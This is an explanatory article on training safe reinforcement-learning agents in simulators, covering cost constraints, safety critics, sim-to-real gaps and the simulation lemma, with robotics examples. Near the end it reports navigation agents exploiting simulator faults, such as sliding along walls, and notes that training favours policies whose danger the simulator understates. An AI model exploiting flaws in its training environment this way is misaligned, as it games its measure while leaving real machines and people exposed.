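# Simulators as borrowed world models for training safe model-free agents

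## What a simulator supplies to an agent without a world model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring good results. Many such agents are model-free, meaning they learn what to do without learning to predict what will happen next. This is a problem for safety, because an agent that cannot predict a crash has to crash, usually many times, before it learns to avoid crashing. Crashes are harmless in a video game, but they can do serious damage on a road or in a laboratory with one expensive robot.

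Simulators offer a way around this. Engineers write software that computes how the car or robot would move, let the agent crash in simulation as often as learning requires, and then run the trained agent on the real machine without the simulator. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained controllers this way for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They then tested them on the hardware with no further learning, in five trials for the car and ten for the robot. One consumer graphics card simulated 5 million steps in under an hour, or 200 million with a different learning algorithm, which is faster than any real robot could practice.

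The simulator predicts the consequences of the agent's actions during training, but it is removed afterwards. How much of the agent's safety remains without it is an open question.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

Suppose a car is approaching a place where something may block the lane. In this example, the car's *state* at each moment is its speed and its distance from whatever lies ahead. The agent takes an *action*, such as holding speed or braking, which leads to a next state. The *dynamics*, p, give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. For a car, they depend on the tyres, brakes, road surface and other people. A *policy*, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, r, a number that represents progress on the task, and learning adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

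One could write safety into the reward by subtracting a large number for every collision. Someone then has to decide how many kilometres of progress a collision is worth, and a number that is a little too small yields a policy that drives fast and pays the fine. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually keep the two apart. They charge a separate number, the *cost* c, for unsafe events, and they set a *cost limit* d, the most cost that a policy may expect to run up. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a formulation that the field credits to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. In the notation of As and colleagues, lightly adapted, the problem is to

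maximize J(π, p) over all policies π, subject to C(π, p) ≤ d,

where J(π, p) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] and C(π, p) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ].

E denotes the average over the randomness in the starting state, the dynamics, and the policy's choice of actions, if the policy is random. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later events less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as a collision now.

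The limit applies to the expected cost, which is an average over many runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process whose temperature must stay below a maximum. Under a CMDP, the temperature can still exceed that maximum on some runs. Similarly, if each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, a car's policy that hits the obstacle on one approach in two hundred is safe by this definition.

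The expected cost C(π, p) depends on the dynamics p as well as the policy π. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both reward and cost under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. The same policy has one expected cost in the simulator and another on the road. A training run in simulation can measure only the simulator cost, although the cost on the road is the one that matters.

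Algorithms commonly solve a CMDP by penalizing cost in the objective. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the policy π is chosen to maximize J − λ(C − d) and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is chosen to minimize it. In practice, λ rises while the policy's cost C is above the limit d and falls while it is below.

### What each kind of agent stores and what it computes

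The plainest model-free method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state and action: an estimate of the total reward to come if it takes a in s. Suppose it does so, collects r, and lands in a new state s′. It then adjusts that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a fresh one, made from the reward just received plus the table's best estimate from s′ onwards. Notice where s′ comes from. The agent does not compute it; it finds itself there. So the entry for taking a blind bend at 25 m/s cannot move until the agent has taken a blind bend at 25 m/s. (A neural network in place of the table spreads the lesson to similar states, which helps, but something similar has to have gone wrong first.)

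To act, such an agent looks up the entries for its current state and takes the action with the highest value. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) contrasts model-free methods, which rely on cached values and need little computation when making a decision, with model-based methods, which simulate at that point what different actions would lead to.

A *world model* is anything that predicts what happens next, given a state and an action. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, defines a model about as broadly, as anything the agent can use to predict the environment's response. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) adds that a model gives reversible access, which means a program can try one action from a state, go back, and try another, in any order. The real world gives only irreversible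 access, since a car that has hit a wall can't return to the state it was in a second earlier.

By that definition a driving simulator is a world model, but training a policy in one isn't usually enough to make it "model-based", because the learning algorithm typically treats the simulator as if it were the world, taking actions and observing the results. It is less confusing to use "model-free" for an agent that, when it acts, has a policy or a table of values and does not predict the next state.

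Prediction can also happen well before the agent has to choose an action. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) distinguish two styles of planning. In decision-time planning, the agent runs its model forward from the current state, picks one action, and usually discards the calculation. In background planning, the model generates imaginary experience that improves a stored table of values, and the agent again acts by looking up values.

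The classic demonstration of background planning is an agent called Dyna-Q. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, tests it in a maze of 47 states. After each real step, Dyna-Q draws n remembered transitions from its model and applies the Q-learning update to each as if it had just happened. With n = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning, and the agent needed about 25 episodes to get close to the best route. With n = 5 it needed about five, and with n = 50 it needed three.

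*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes how a model-based system can simulate training data for a model-free one, so that plans are "amortized into cached values." Training in a simulator is the extreme case, because all of the agent's training experience is simulated and the agent loses access to the model when training ends.

The distinction between agents with and without a world model may be less clear inside a neural network than these definitions suggest. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats agents with the DRC architecture, which train without an explicit world model, as potential decision-time planners. A network could in principle learn something like a world model of its own. If a policy trained in a simulator did so, that model would be a copy of the simulator, including the simulator's errors.

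### The braking car

Suppose the car can see 20 m ahead, and an obstacle appears right at the edge of that view. The car brakes as hard as its tyres allow, which slows it at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². From speed v it comes to rest after

v² / (2μg) metres.

The formula for stopping distance comes from setting the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², equal to the work done by friction, μmg times the distance. The mass m cancels. The formula leaves out reaction time, slopes and hot brakes, but it is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong.

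Suppose the simulator uses μ = 0.8, roughly the value for a dry road. Setting the stopping distance to 20 m gives v = √(2 × 0.8 × 9.81 × 20) = 17.7 m/s, about 64 km/h. The simulated car stops after 18.4 m at 17 m/s, but at 18 m/s it needs 20.6 m and collides. If reward rises with speed and each collision has a cost of 1, then the best steady speed under any strict cost limit is 17.7 m/s, and a successful training run will converge to it.

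The policy stores that speed, but not the formula or a value of 0.8 for μ that someone could look up and change. Friction never varied in training, so training did not push the policy to adjust its speed to friction. A car that stored the formula could recalculate the speed for a different μ, but it would first need to find the new μ, which is a separate and difficult problem.

A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate if only reward matters. Alver and Precup call a model performance-resembling, for a given set of policies, when any policy that does at least as well as another in the model also does at least as well in the world. A model can get a lot wrong and still rank policies correctly. A cost limit requires more accuracy, because the simulator must also show which policies stay within the limit. For example, driving slower never causes more collisions with the obstacle, whatever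 the friction, so a simulator whose μ is far off still ranks the speeds correctly by cost, but it puts the boundary between safe and unsafe speeds in the wrong place.

### Three questions about a world model

The question of whether an agent "has a world model" combines three questions whose answers vary independently: who built the model, who holds it once the agent is at work, and when the agent consults it.

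In their survey, Moerland and colleagues distinguish known models, which people supply, from learned ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, plans with the rules of the game, which its designers supplied, while Dyna learns its model from experience. They note that methods with a known model can ignore uncertainty about the model. This does not carry over to physics engines, although people write those too, because the rules of chess define the game exactly, whereas a tyre model only approximates a real tyre. According to As and colleagues, even the best simulators often fail to mirror the real world precisely. The resulting difference in how the simulator and the real system respond to the same policy is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

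Who holds the model matters because an agent can improve a model only if it still has it. In another of the textbook's mazes, the path that Dyna-Q had learned became blocked after 1,000 steps. The agent wandered behind the barrier for a while, updated its model, and found the other path. When a shortcut opened in a different maze, plain Dyna-Q never found it, because its model contained no shortcut and planning therefore gave the agent no reason to look for one. In the blocked maze, Dyna-Q discovered that its model was too optimistic by walking into the barrier, and learning that way would be unsafe in a car.

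An agent can consult the model before every action, between actions (as Dyna-Q does), or never.

| Arrangement | Who built the model | Who holds it after release | When the agent consults it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine used only in training | Engineers, from equations | The developers | Never, once released |
| Learned simulator used only in training | A learning algorithm, from recorded data | The developers | Never, once released |
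| Learned model inside the agent | A learning algorithm, from experience | The agent | Before it acts |
| Physics engine run on board | Engineers, from equations | The agent | Before it acts |

A *borrowed model* is one that training uses and the deployed agent lacks. The physics engine used to train the race car and the Go1 was borrowed. So is a neural network that is fitted to driving logs and used to train a policy, but not deployed with it. A *carried model* is part of the deployed agent, which can consult it before acting and update it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names MuZero and PlaNet as notable agents that plan at decision time, and both use learned models. The braking car with its formula on board would be carrying a very small physics engine.

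The same software can serve as either a borrowed model or a carried one. For example, As and colleagues trained their agents in a version of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. If a robot instead ran that engine on its own computer to try out a few possible moves before making one, the engine would be a carried model.

### Early history

Researchers were using simulators as borrowed world models before the current terms for the practice existed. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (1990), Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz evolved if-then rules for a plane evading a missile. They used a simple flight simulator because mistakes on real systems "may be costly or dangerous". They called the simulator the "world model", and it was separate from the rules that controlled the plane. They also tested the rules in a simulator that differed from the training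 one, and found that training under too regular conditions was riskier than training under conditions more varied than the target's. This was an early hint of *domain randomization* (training across many randomly varied simulators). In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey's *Noise and The Reality Gap* responded to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that programs that work on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. They evolved neural-network controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under 6 cm across, in simulations with no noise, the noise measured on the robot, and double that noise, then ran the controllers on the real robot. Behaviour in simulation and on the robot matched best with the measured noise, though the experimenters scored the match subjectively. They added that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

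## Learning to avoid danger from simulated failures

Roboticists today train in simulators for much the same reason as Grefenstette and colleagues did in 1990. The usual way of putting it is that the agent visits unsafe states only in simulation. That phrase combines three claims:

- training harms nobody;
- the agent learns which states are bad;
- the deployed agent stays out of them.

Using a simulator ensures safety only during training. What the simulator contains and how the training program responds to a failure determine whether the agent learns about a danger. An agent that has learned about a danger may still fail to avoid it in the real world if the simulator doesn't match reality closely enough.

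An early drone experiment shows that harmless training can still produce a machine that crashes. *CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) trained a neural network entirely in simulation to steer a small quadrotor through hallways using a single camera. The network scores 1,681 possible flight directions, one for each cell of a 41 × 41 grid over the camera image. During training, the simulator placed the drone at a random spot in a virtual hallway, tried every direction, and measured how close each one brought the drone to a wall or a piece of furniture. A real drone could not return to the same spot 1,681 times, especially after a collision.

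Sadeghi and Levine then flew real drones in two university buildings. In the first, the drone covered 164 m and had 6 collisions. In the second, which had narrower hallways and stronger air currents, it covered 55 m and had 4. The network had learned something from the simulated crashes, since a simpler network that only looked for open space ahead crashed 13 and 7 times over almost the same distances. But the real drone still crashed about every 27 m, or two minutes, in the first building and about every 14 m, or one minute, in the second. In a realistic simulated hallway, about 40% of flights covered 1.2 km without a collision.

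In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed "simulated exploration" as one way to let an agent try unfamiliar actions without disaster. They argued that the more an agent explores in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe. But they thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then act more conservatively outside it.

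Barrington (2023) points out in *Absolutist AI* that an agent that keeps learning after deployment still has to try some actions that don't look best, and a few of those could be catastrophic. Its developers also have less control over the data it learns from. A policy that stops learning at deployment avoids both problems, but it can never learn about a danger that the simulator left out.

### How a simulated fall changes the policy

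Modern training programs run thousands of simulations at once. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained walking policies for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, in 4,096 parallel simulations. Each simulated robot receives a random speed command and acts for 24 steps. The program then pools the results, adjusts the policy slightly and repeats. Training on flat ground took 2,000 rounds and one hour on a single graphics card. At 50 decisions per second, this adds up to about 45 days of simulated walking across all the robots.

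The program also has to turn each failure into a number. This is easier in a simulator than on a real robot, because the simulator computes every position and contact force exactly. In *LOCU* (2026), for example, the balance limit for simulated legged robots is a tilt of 15° from upright.

What happens to the cost next depends on the algorithm. In the most common approach, called *primal-dual*, the multiplier λ acts as a price on cost. After each round, the program updates it as follows:

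λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is now the policy's measured cost and η is a step size. Suppose the braking car starts out driving too fast and hits the obstacle on 30% of its approaches, with a limit of 0.01 and a step size of 1. Then λ rises by 0.29 per round. At some point a collision costs more than the extra speed is worth, and the policy slows down. Once the collisions stop completely, C is 0 and λ falls by only 0.01 per round, so it takes 29 rounds to undo one round of increase. In the meantime, the car drives more slowly than it needs to.

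Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, criticize this kind of delay and remove the multiplier. Their algorithm estimates the policy's cost in each round. If the cost is at most the limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step towards higher reward. Otherwise it ignores reward and takes one step towards lower cost. At the end, it picks a policy at random from those that passed the check.

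They prove that the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, compared with 1/T^¼ in an earlier analysis of a primal-dual method. After 10,000 rounds, those factors are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants, which can matter a lot. As and colleagues used both approaches in their experiments. Both proofs concern the environment in which the agent trains, so if that environment is a simulator, the proofs bound the number of simulated crashes.

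### What happens after the failure

With either a multiplier or CRPO's switching, what the agent learns about states beyond a failure depends on whether the simulation continues. If a fallen robot can keep moving its legs and incurs a cost for every second on the ground, the agent can learn that getting up quickly incurs less cost than lying there.

Many training programs end the episode when the agent falls, which teaches it that it will receive no further reward. This works as a punishment if rewards are positive. But if the agent loses a point for every second it has not reached its goal, ending the episode stops the losses, and the best policy may be to fall immediately. Designers can avoid this by adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative.

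Ending the episode can also understate the cost of a fall. Suppose each step on the ground adds a cost of 1. The total is 1 if the episode ends at the first such step, but it approaches 100 if the robot stays down and the episode continues with a discount factor of 0.99. To keep early endings from distorting the measured cost, the *LOCU* experiments run every episode for a fixed length and hold the state and reward constant after a fall. This makes the measurement more consistent, although a frozen robot still can't learn how to get up.

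Chane-Sane and colleagues identify a similar problem with less severe violations, such as a motor exceeding its torque limit. If any violation ends the episode, the agent never sees what happens next and never learns to recover. Their method instead multiplies all later rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of the violation. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can learn that returning within the limit preserves more of its reward. For torque and most other limits, the maximum δ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. For knee or body collisions and hard foot impacts, δ can reach 1, which removes all future reward.

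In simulation on flat ground, the robot learned to walk with this gradual penalty, but not with a version that removed all future reward at any violation. That version earned a total reward of 0, probably because an untrained robot is always violating at least one of its more than 60 limits, so it never received useful feedback. The gradual version earned 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A competing method that adds penalties to the learning objective earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

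The policies then ran on a real Solo-12 without further training. The robot had to cross stairs from the front and sideways, a slope, and a platform about as high as its body. Four separately trained policies each made ten attempts at every obstacle. They succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also treated following the speed command as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

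These success rates don't measure how often the robot fell. In Chane-Sane and colleagues' work, the version with the lower success rate often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways, which counts as failing the task but may have been the safer choice.

### Safety critics

The methods so far build everything the agent learned from failing into the policy itself. Another option is to store it separately. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a second network, called a *safety critic*, to estimate how likely an action is to lead to failure. It learns in much the same way as Q-learning:

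Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise γ_safe E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state, s′. Before the agent acts, the program discards any action whose value is above a threshold ε. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest value.

The discount γ_safe makes distant failures look less likely than they are. With γ_safe = 0.9, a failure certain to happen in 10 steps has a value of 0.35, while one certain to happen in 30 steps has a value of 0.04. A threshold of 0.05 would allow the action that leads to the later failure, even if the agent could not escape it afterwards.

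Srinivasan and colleagues first trained each agent on an easier task, where failures were acceptable, and then had it learn a harder one with the critic's help. A simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster speed, it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with two lava pits, a threshold of 0.2 let the agent take the short route between the pits, while a threshold of 0.05 made it go around them.

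The experiments show that a sense of danger can carry over from one task to a harder one, but both stages took place in simulation, so the experiments don't test whether it carries over to a real robot. The paper's safety proof also assumes that the critic is accurate and that the first stage covered all the states and actions the agent meets in the second. A new environment could easily break both assumptions.

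A safety critic gives the deployed agent a small part of what a world model would provide. It can predict whether an action is likely to end in failure, but not the next state, so the agent can't use it to plan a sequence of moves.

### Tests on real machines

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar prediction of danger with a way to back out of it. It adds a safety layer to vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The layer leaves the original model unchanged.

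One part, the risk predictor, receives recent images, the robot's joint positions and the next proposed action. It estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it would occur, with separate estimates for the robot (such as a collision or a stuck arm) and for the objects it handles (such as a dropped cup). About once a second, a small network called the decider uses these estimates to choose whether to continue, save the current position as safe, or move the arm back to a saved position. After the arm moves back, the original model tries again, and it may act differently because its actions are partly random.

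Lou and colleagues trained the decider in simulation, penalizing it for every hazard the simulator detected. In simulated tests on one model, the full system reduced the share of runs with a robot hazard from 20.8% to 5.2%. When the robot tried a new action without first moving back, the share fell only to 16.6%. They then transferred the decider unchanged to a pair of real robot arms, which folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs of each task. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the robot completed its tasks about as often as before.

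This is good evidence that a decision about when to retreat can transfer from a simulator, but weaker evidence that the ability to recognize danger can, because the researchers fine-tuned the risk predictor on labelled real-world images. The decider receives no images, only joint positions, risk estimates and a few facts about its saved positions and progress, so differences between simulated and real cameras affect it much less. Moving the arm back also cannot undo some kinds of damage, such as a broken cup.

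Drone flights offer a more direct test of a policy that learned only in simulation. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), such a policy flew a real quadrotor with no further training and reached all 12 of its goals. Eleven of the 12 legs were free of collisions, and on the other the drone intruded by up to 8 cm. With one failure in 12 legs, the true failure rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 30%. A motion-capture system tracked the drone's position, so the test avoided most of the perception problems that a drone with only a camera would face.

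On a real Unitree Go1, As and colleagues found that policies from RAMU, an earlier method designed to be robust to simulator error, fell in 88% of trials with RAMU's default settings. Policies from their own method never fell.

### A hazard nobody programmed

On one of Sadeghi and Levine's flights, the drone turned towards a corner, changed height to pass through an opening in a wall, and crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it. The penalty used in training was fine, since it covered collisions with any obstacle, but the simulated hallways had contained no reflective doors.

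Training in simulation can still help with unfamiliar objects. The same drone followed a staircase upwards, although it had never seen stairs in training, and flew around a chair that someone placed in its path. Stairs and chairs look like obstacles, unlike the reflective door, which looked like more hallway.

The problem is worse if the simulator doesn't penalize a hazard. Suppose the braking car has a heavy crate on its back seat, and the crate slides forward and injures the driver if the car brakes harder than 0.5 g. To stop within 20 m without moving the crate, the car can travel at no more than √(2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 20) = 14.0 m/s, or about 50 km/h. The policy from the simulator drives at 17.7 m/s and brakes at 0.8 g, because training penalized it only for hitting the obstacle.

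None of the training methods above would correct this. The policy's measured cost is zero, so λ does not rise. Because the policy is within the limit, CRPO takes another step towards higher reward. The episode doesn't end, so a safety critic learns that hard braking has no risk of failure. If the car had started training at a safe 13 m/s, the reward for speed would have pushed it up to 17.7 m/s, so training would have made it more dangerous. Millions of extra practice runs would not help, and a perfect simulation of the crate would help only if someone also added a cost for the injury.

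Engineers could add a rule that limits braking to 0.5 g, but only if they thought of the crate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter with a built-in routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. They are much less practical for an agent that runs a power grid, which could fail in very many ways.

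Barrington proposes absolute prohibitions on extremely harmful acts, partly to guard against behaviour an agent learns from a faulty simulation. A broad rule against injuring people would cover the crate in principle, even if nobody had thought of crates. But the car would have to recognize that braking hard could injure someone, which it did not learn in its simulator.

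## How simulator error becomes real harm

The car with the crate was dangerous because its designers had overlooked an injury. But designers who list every hazard correctly can still release a harmful policy if the simulator incorrectly predicts where the policy's actions lead.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as the difference between its score in simulation and its score on the same measure in the real environment. For safety, the measure is expected cost, C. With real dynamics p and simulated dynamics p̂, the gap is C(π, p) − C(π, p̂), and a positive gap means the simulator understated the danger.

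The gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A car moving at walking pace can stop in time on almost any surface, so a simulator with the wrong friction still predicts the correct collision cost of zero. The same simulator's prediction can be badly wrong for a faster car.

### Where the gap comes from

Liu and colleagues sort the causes into four groups: observation, action, transition and reward. Experiments with LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, provide examples of the first three. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) had it drive around obstacles in a real laboratory and in a simulated copy they built from a 3D scan.

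An *observation gap* is a difference between what the robot senses in simulation and in reality. The simulated LoCoBot always received its exact position. The real one estimated its position from its wheels and motion sensors and was off by about 40 cm on average, although it had to stop within 20 cm of its goal. The researchers replaced its arm with a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 cm.

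An *action gap* is a difference between what the robot is commanded to do and what it does. In the simulator's usual settings, a command to move forward 25 cm moved the robot exactly 25 cm. No real robot is that precise, and the same list of commands can take it to very different places. Delays have a similar effect. If the braking car's brakes respond a tenth of a second late, it travels another 1.8 m at 17.7 m/s before it starts to slow down. Because it had no distance to spare, it hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s.

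A *transition gap* is a difference between how the simulated and real worlds respond to an action that the robot carried out as intended. For example, the simulated LoCoBot slid along a wall when it drove into one, while the real robot stopped.

A *reward gap*, or *cost gap*, is a difference between the number the simulator computes and the outcome people care about. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, the simulator counted a collision only when the quadrotor's centre of mass entered an obstacle. A real quadrotor's propellers would have hit the obstacle sooner.

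### The braking car on a slippery road

The braking car learned to drive at 17.7 m/s in a simulator with a friction of 0.8, where it needs exactly 20 m to stop. Suppose the real road is wet and its friction is 0.5. The car now needs

17.7² / (2 × 0.5 × 9.81) = 32 m,

but the obstacle is still 20 m away. Its speed when it gets there is √(17.7² − 2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 20), or about 10.8 m/s (39 km/h). It has lost only five-eighths of its kinetic energy. The policy's collision rate is zero in simulation and 100% on the wet road whenever an obstacle appears at the edge of its view.

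At any one moment, the simulator is slightly wrong. In the first tenth of a second of braking, the real car loses 0.49 m/s of speed and the simulated car loses 0.78 m/s. But the simulated car slows too much at every step, so the errors add up. When the real car hits the obstacle, after 1.4 seconds, the simulated car is still 2.9 m short of it and has slowed to 6.7 m/s.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits this kind of error into two parts. A *response error* occurs when the simulator gives the wrong reward for the system's actual state. A *state-displacement error* occurs when the system has drifted into a different state from the simulated one. The error in the braking car's collision cost comes entirely from state displacement. The simulator assigns the correct cost to touching an obstacle, but the simulated car never reaches the obstacle.

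An error in the other direction would have been much less serious. If the simulator had used a friction of 0.5 and the real road had 0.8, the car would have learned to drive at 14.0 m/s and would have stopped with 7.5 m to spare. The car would have been safe, but 21% slower than necessary. Tangri and Calliess (2026) make the same point more generally in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, where the sim-to-real gap reduces a policy's safety margin only when the simulator is optimistic.

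### How small errors accumulate

How much harm can a nearly correct simulator hide? Kearns and Singh gave a general answer in 2002, now known as the *simulation lemma*. The version that Tangri and Calliess use for costs depends on the discount factor γ and on three other numbers:

- c_max, the highest cost that the agent can incur in one step;
- ε₀, the difference between the simulated and real starting states;
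- ε_T, the difference between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations that the policy encounters in simulation.

Both differences are total variation distances, which run from 0 (the probabilities are identical) to 1 (the two never produce the same state). If ε_T is 0.001, one can pair simulated steps with real ones so that they lead to different states once in 1,000 steps on average.

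The worst possible policy incurs c_max at every step forever. Its total discounted cost, M, is c_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1 − γ).

Now imagine a run that follows the simulator for t steps and then switches to the real dynamics for good. If t is 0, every step is real. As t grows, the run becomes entirely simulated. Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition, from real to simulated. With a probability of about ε_T, that transition now leads to a different state, and this can change the later cost by at most M. Discounting reduces the effect by a factor of γᵗ⁺¹. Moving the switch by one step therefore changes the expected cost by at most

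γᵗ⁺¹ ε_T M.

Adding this up over every t gives γ ε_T M/(1 − γ), because γ + γ² + γ³ + … equals γ/(1 − γ). (The error may be larger at some steps than at others, but ε_T is a discounted average, so the sum is the same.) A difference in starting states can add at most ε₀M. The real and simulated costs therefore differ by no more than

ε = c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γ ε_T/(1 − γ)).

Suppose c_max is 1, γ is 0.99, the starting states match exactly, and ε_T is 0.001. Then

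ε = 100 × (0.99 × 0.001/0.01) = 9.9.

A policy with no cost in simulation could have an expected cost of up to 9.9 in reality, out of a possible 100. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, an ε_T of 0.001 means one wrong step every 20 seconds. To guarantee a real cost of at most 1, the simulator could be wrong only about once in 10,000 steps.

The term 1 − γ appears twice in the formula because a longer run gives the simulator more chances to be wrong and leaves more time for each error to incur costs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as growth with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes that horizon ten times longer and raises the bound from 9.9 out of a possible 100 to 999 out of a possible 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing.

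### Why this is a worst case

A real cost of 9.9 is possible, but only in an extreme situation. Suppose the policy's first action has a 10% chance of leading to an inescapable trap that has a cost of 1 at every step. The simulator leaves out the trap but is perfect everywhere else. The first step has a weight of only 1 − γ, or 0.01, so the average error ε_T is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The expected cost is exactly 9.9.

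If the error is at most 0.001 in every state, the bound can be lower. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof counts some errors more than once, because at every step it adds new departures from the simulated path, even for runs that have already left it. Correcting this reduces the bound from 9.9 to about 9.0. With γ at 0.999, it falls from 999 to about 500.

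*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies a similar limit to runs of fixed length. After H steps, the probabilities of the simulated and real states differ by at most H times the error per step, and never by more than 1.

Lobel and Parr also show that no lower bound is possible without further assumptions. Their example, restated in terms of cost, has one safe state and one state that costs 1 per step. In the simulator, the agent stays in the safe state forever. In reality, it has a 0.001 chance of leaving at each step, and once it leaves, it never comes back.

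For most robots, simulator error is less dangerous than the lemma assumes, which is that any departure from the simulated path could lead to the worst possible future. Many errors lead to harmless states, and a policy that keeps observing its surroundings can often correct for a small drift. For example, a walking robot that places its foot 1 cm too far forward usually adjusts its next step.

The lemma's bound also doesn't depend on how far apart the simulated and real states are. If the simulator predicts that the car will be at 10.000 m and the real car ends up at 10.001 m, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the car had ended up in a ditch. On the wet road, the car's predicted and actual states differ at every step of braking, so the lemma gives no useful limit on its cost. The lemma is more useful for rare events that the simulator omits, such as a patch of ice. A version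 used by As and colleagues measures the distance between the predicted and actual states, which suits physical systems better.

### Why safety can suffer more than performance

Despite the friction error, the car in the braking example drives at 17.7 m/s on the wet road, just as it did in training, and earns the same reward until an obstacle appears. If obstacles are rare, a month of driving data could show that the simulator predicts the car's performance almost perfectly, even though its predicted collision rate is completely wrong.

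Rare events also make a simulator hard to check, because engineers test simulators against recordings of real machines, and most recordings show ordinary operation. People rarely crash cars or robots on purpose to collect data. Even Kadian and colleagues, whose small robot moved in steps of 25 cm, ended a run after 40 collisions to prevent damage.

A simulator that fits ordinary recordings well can still be wrong about emergencies. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for models learned from data. Its bound has one term for the model's error on that data and another for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. A tyre model might match thousands of hours of gentle driving and still be wrong about a skid. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*,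 warned that mismatches between a driving simulator and the world may lead to serious errors.

Some experimental evidence suggests that dangerous states are harder to simulate. In one experiment, As and colleagues compared the predictions of several simulators with different physical settings as a four-legged robot moved. The predictions disagreed most when the robot was stumbling or flipping over. This evidence is indirect because it shows how much the simulators disagreed with one another, not how far each was from reality. A direct test would need measurements from many real falls.

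The other reason is that training favours policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a real cost of 1, and the simulator measures each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a program picks the policy with the lowest simulated cost, that simulated cost will be about 0.68, even though the policy's real cost is still 1. A longer search would usually find a policy whose cost the simulator underestimates even more.

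A cost limit doesn't prevent simulator error from causing real harm. If driving faster earns more reward, training favors the fastest policy that stays within the limit in simulation. Policies whose danger the simulator understates are more likely to pass this check than those whose danger it overstates, so the policies that pass are more likely to be worse than they look.

In 2019, Kadian and colleagues reported that agents in Habitat, a popular navigation simulator, learned to drive into walls and slide around corners. Some of their paths were shorter than the best route a physical robot could take. In the laboratory, the same behaviour left the real robot stuck against a wall.

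They tested nine navigation models both in the simulator and on the real robot. The models' success rates in simulation and in reality had a correlation of only 0.18, which they attributed largely to agents exploiting simulator faults such as sliding. Adjusting a few of the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844, but this required real test runs to compare against. The correlation measures how well the simulator predicts which models succeed more often, not whether any of them is safe.

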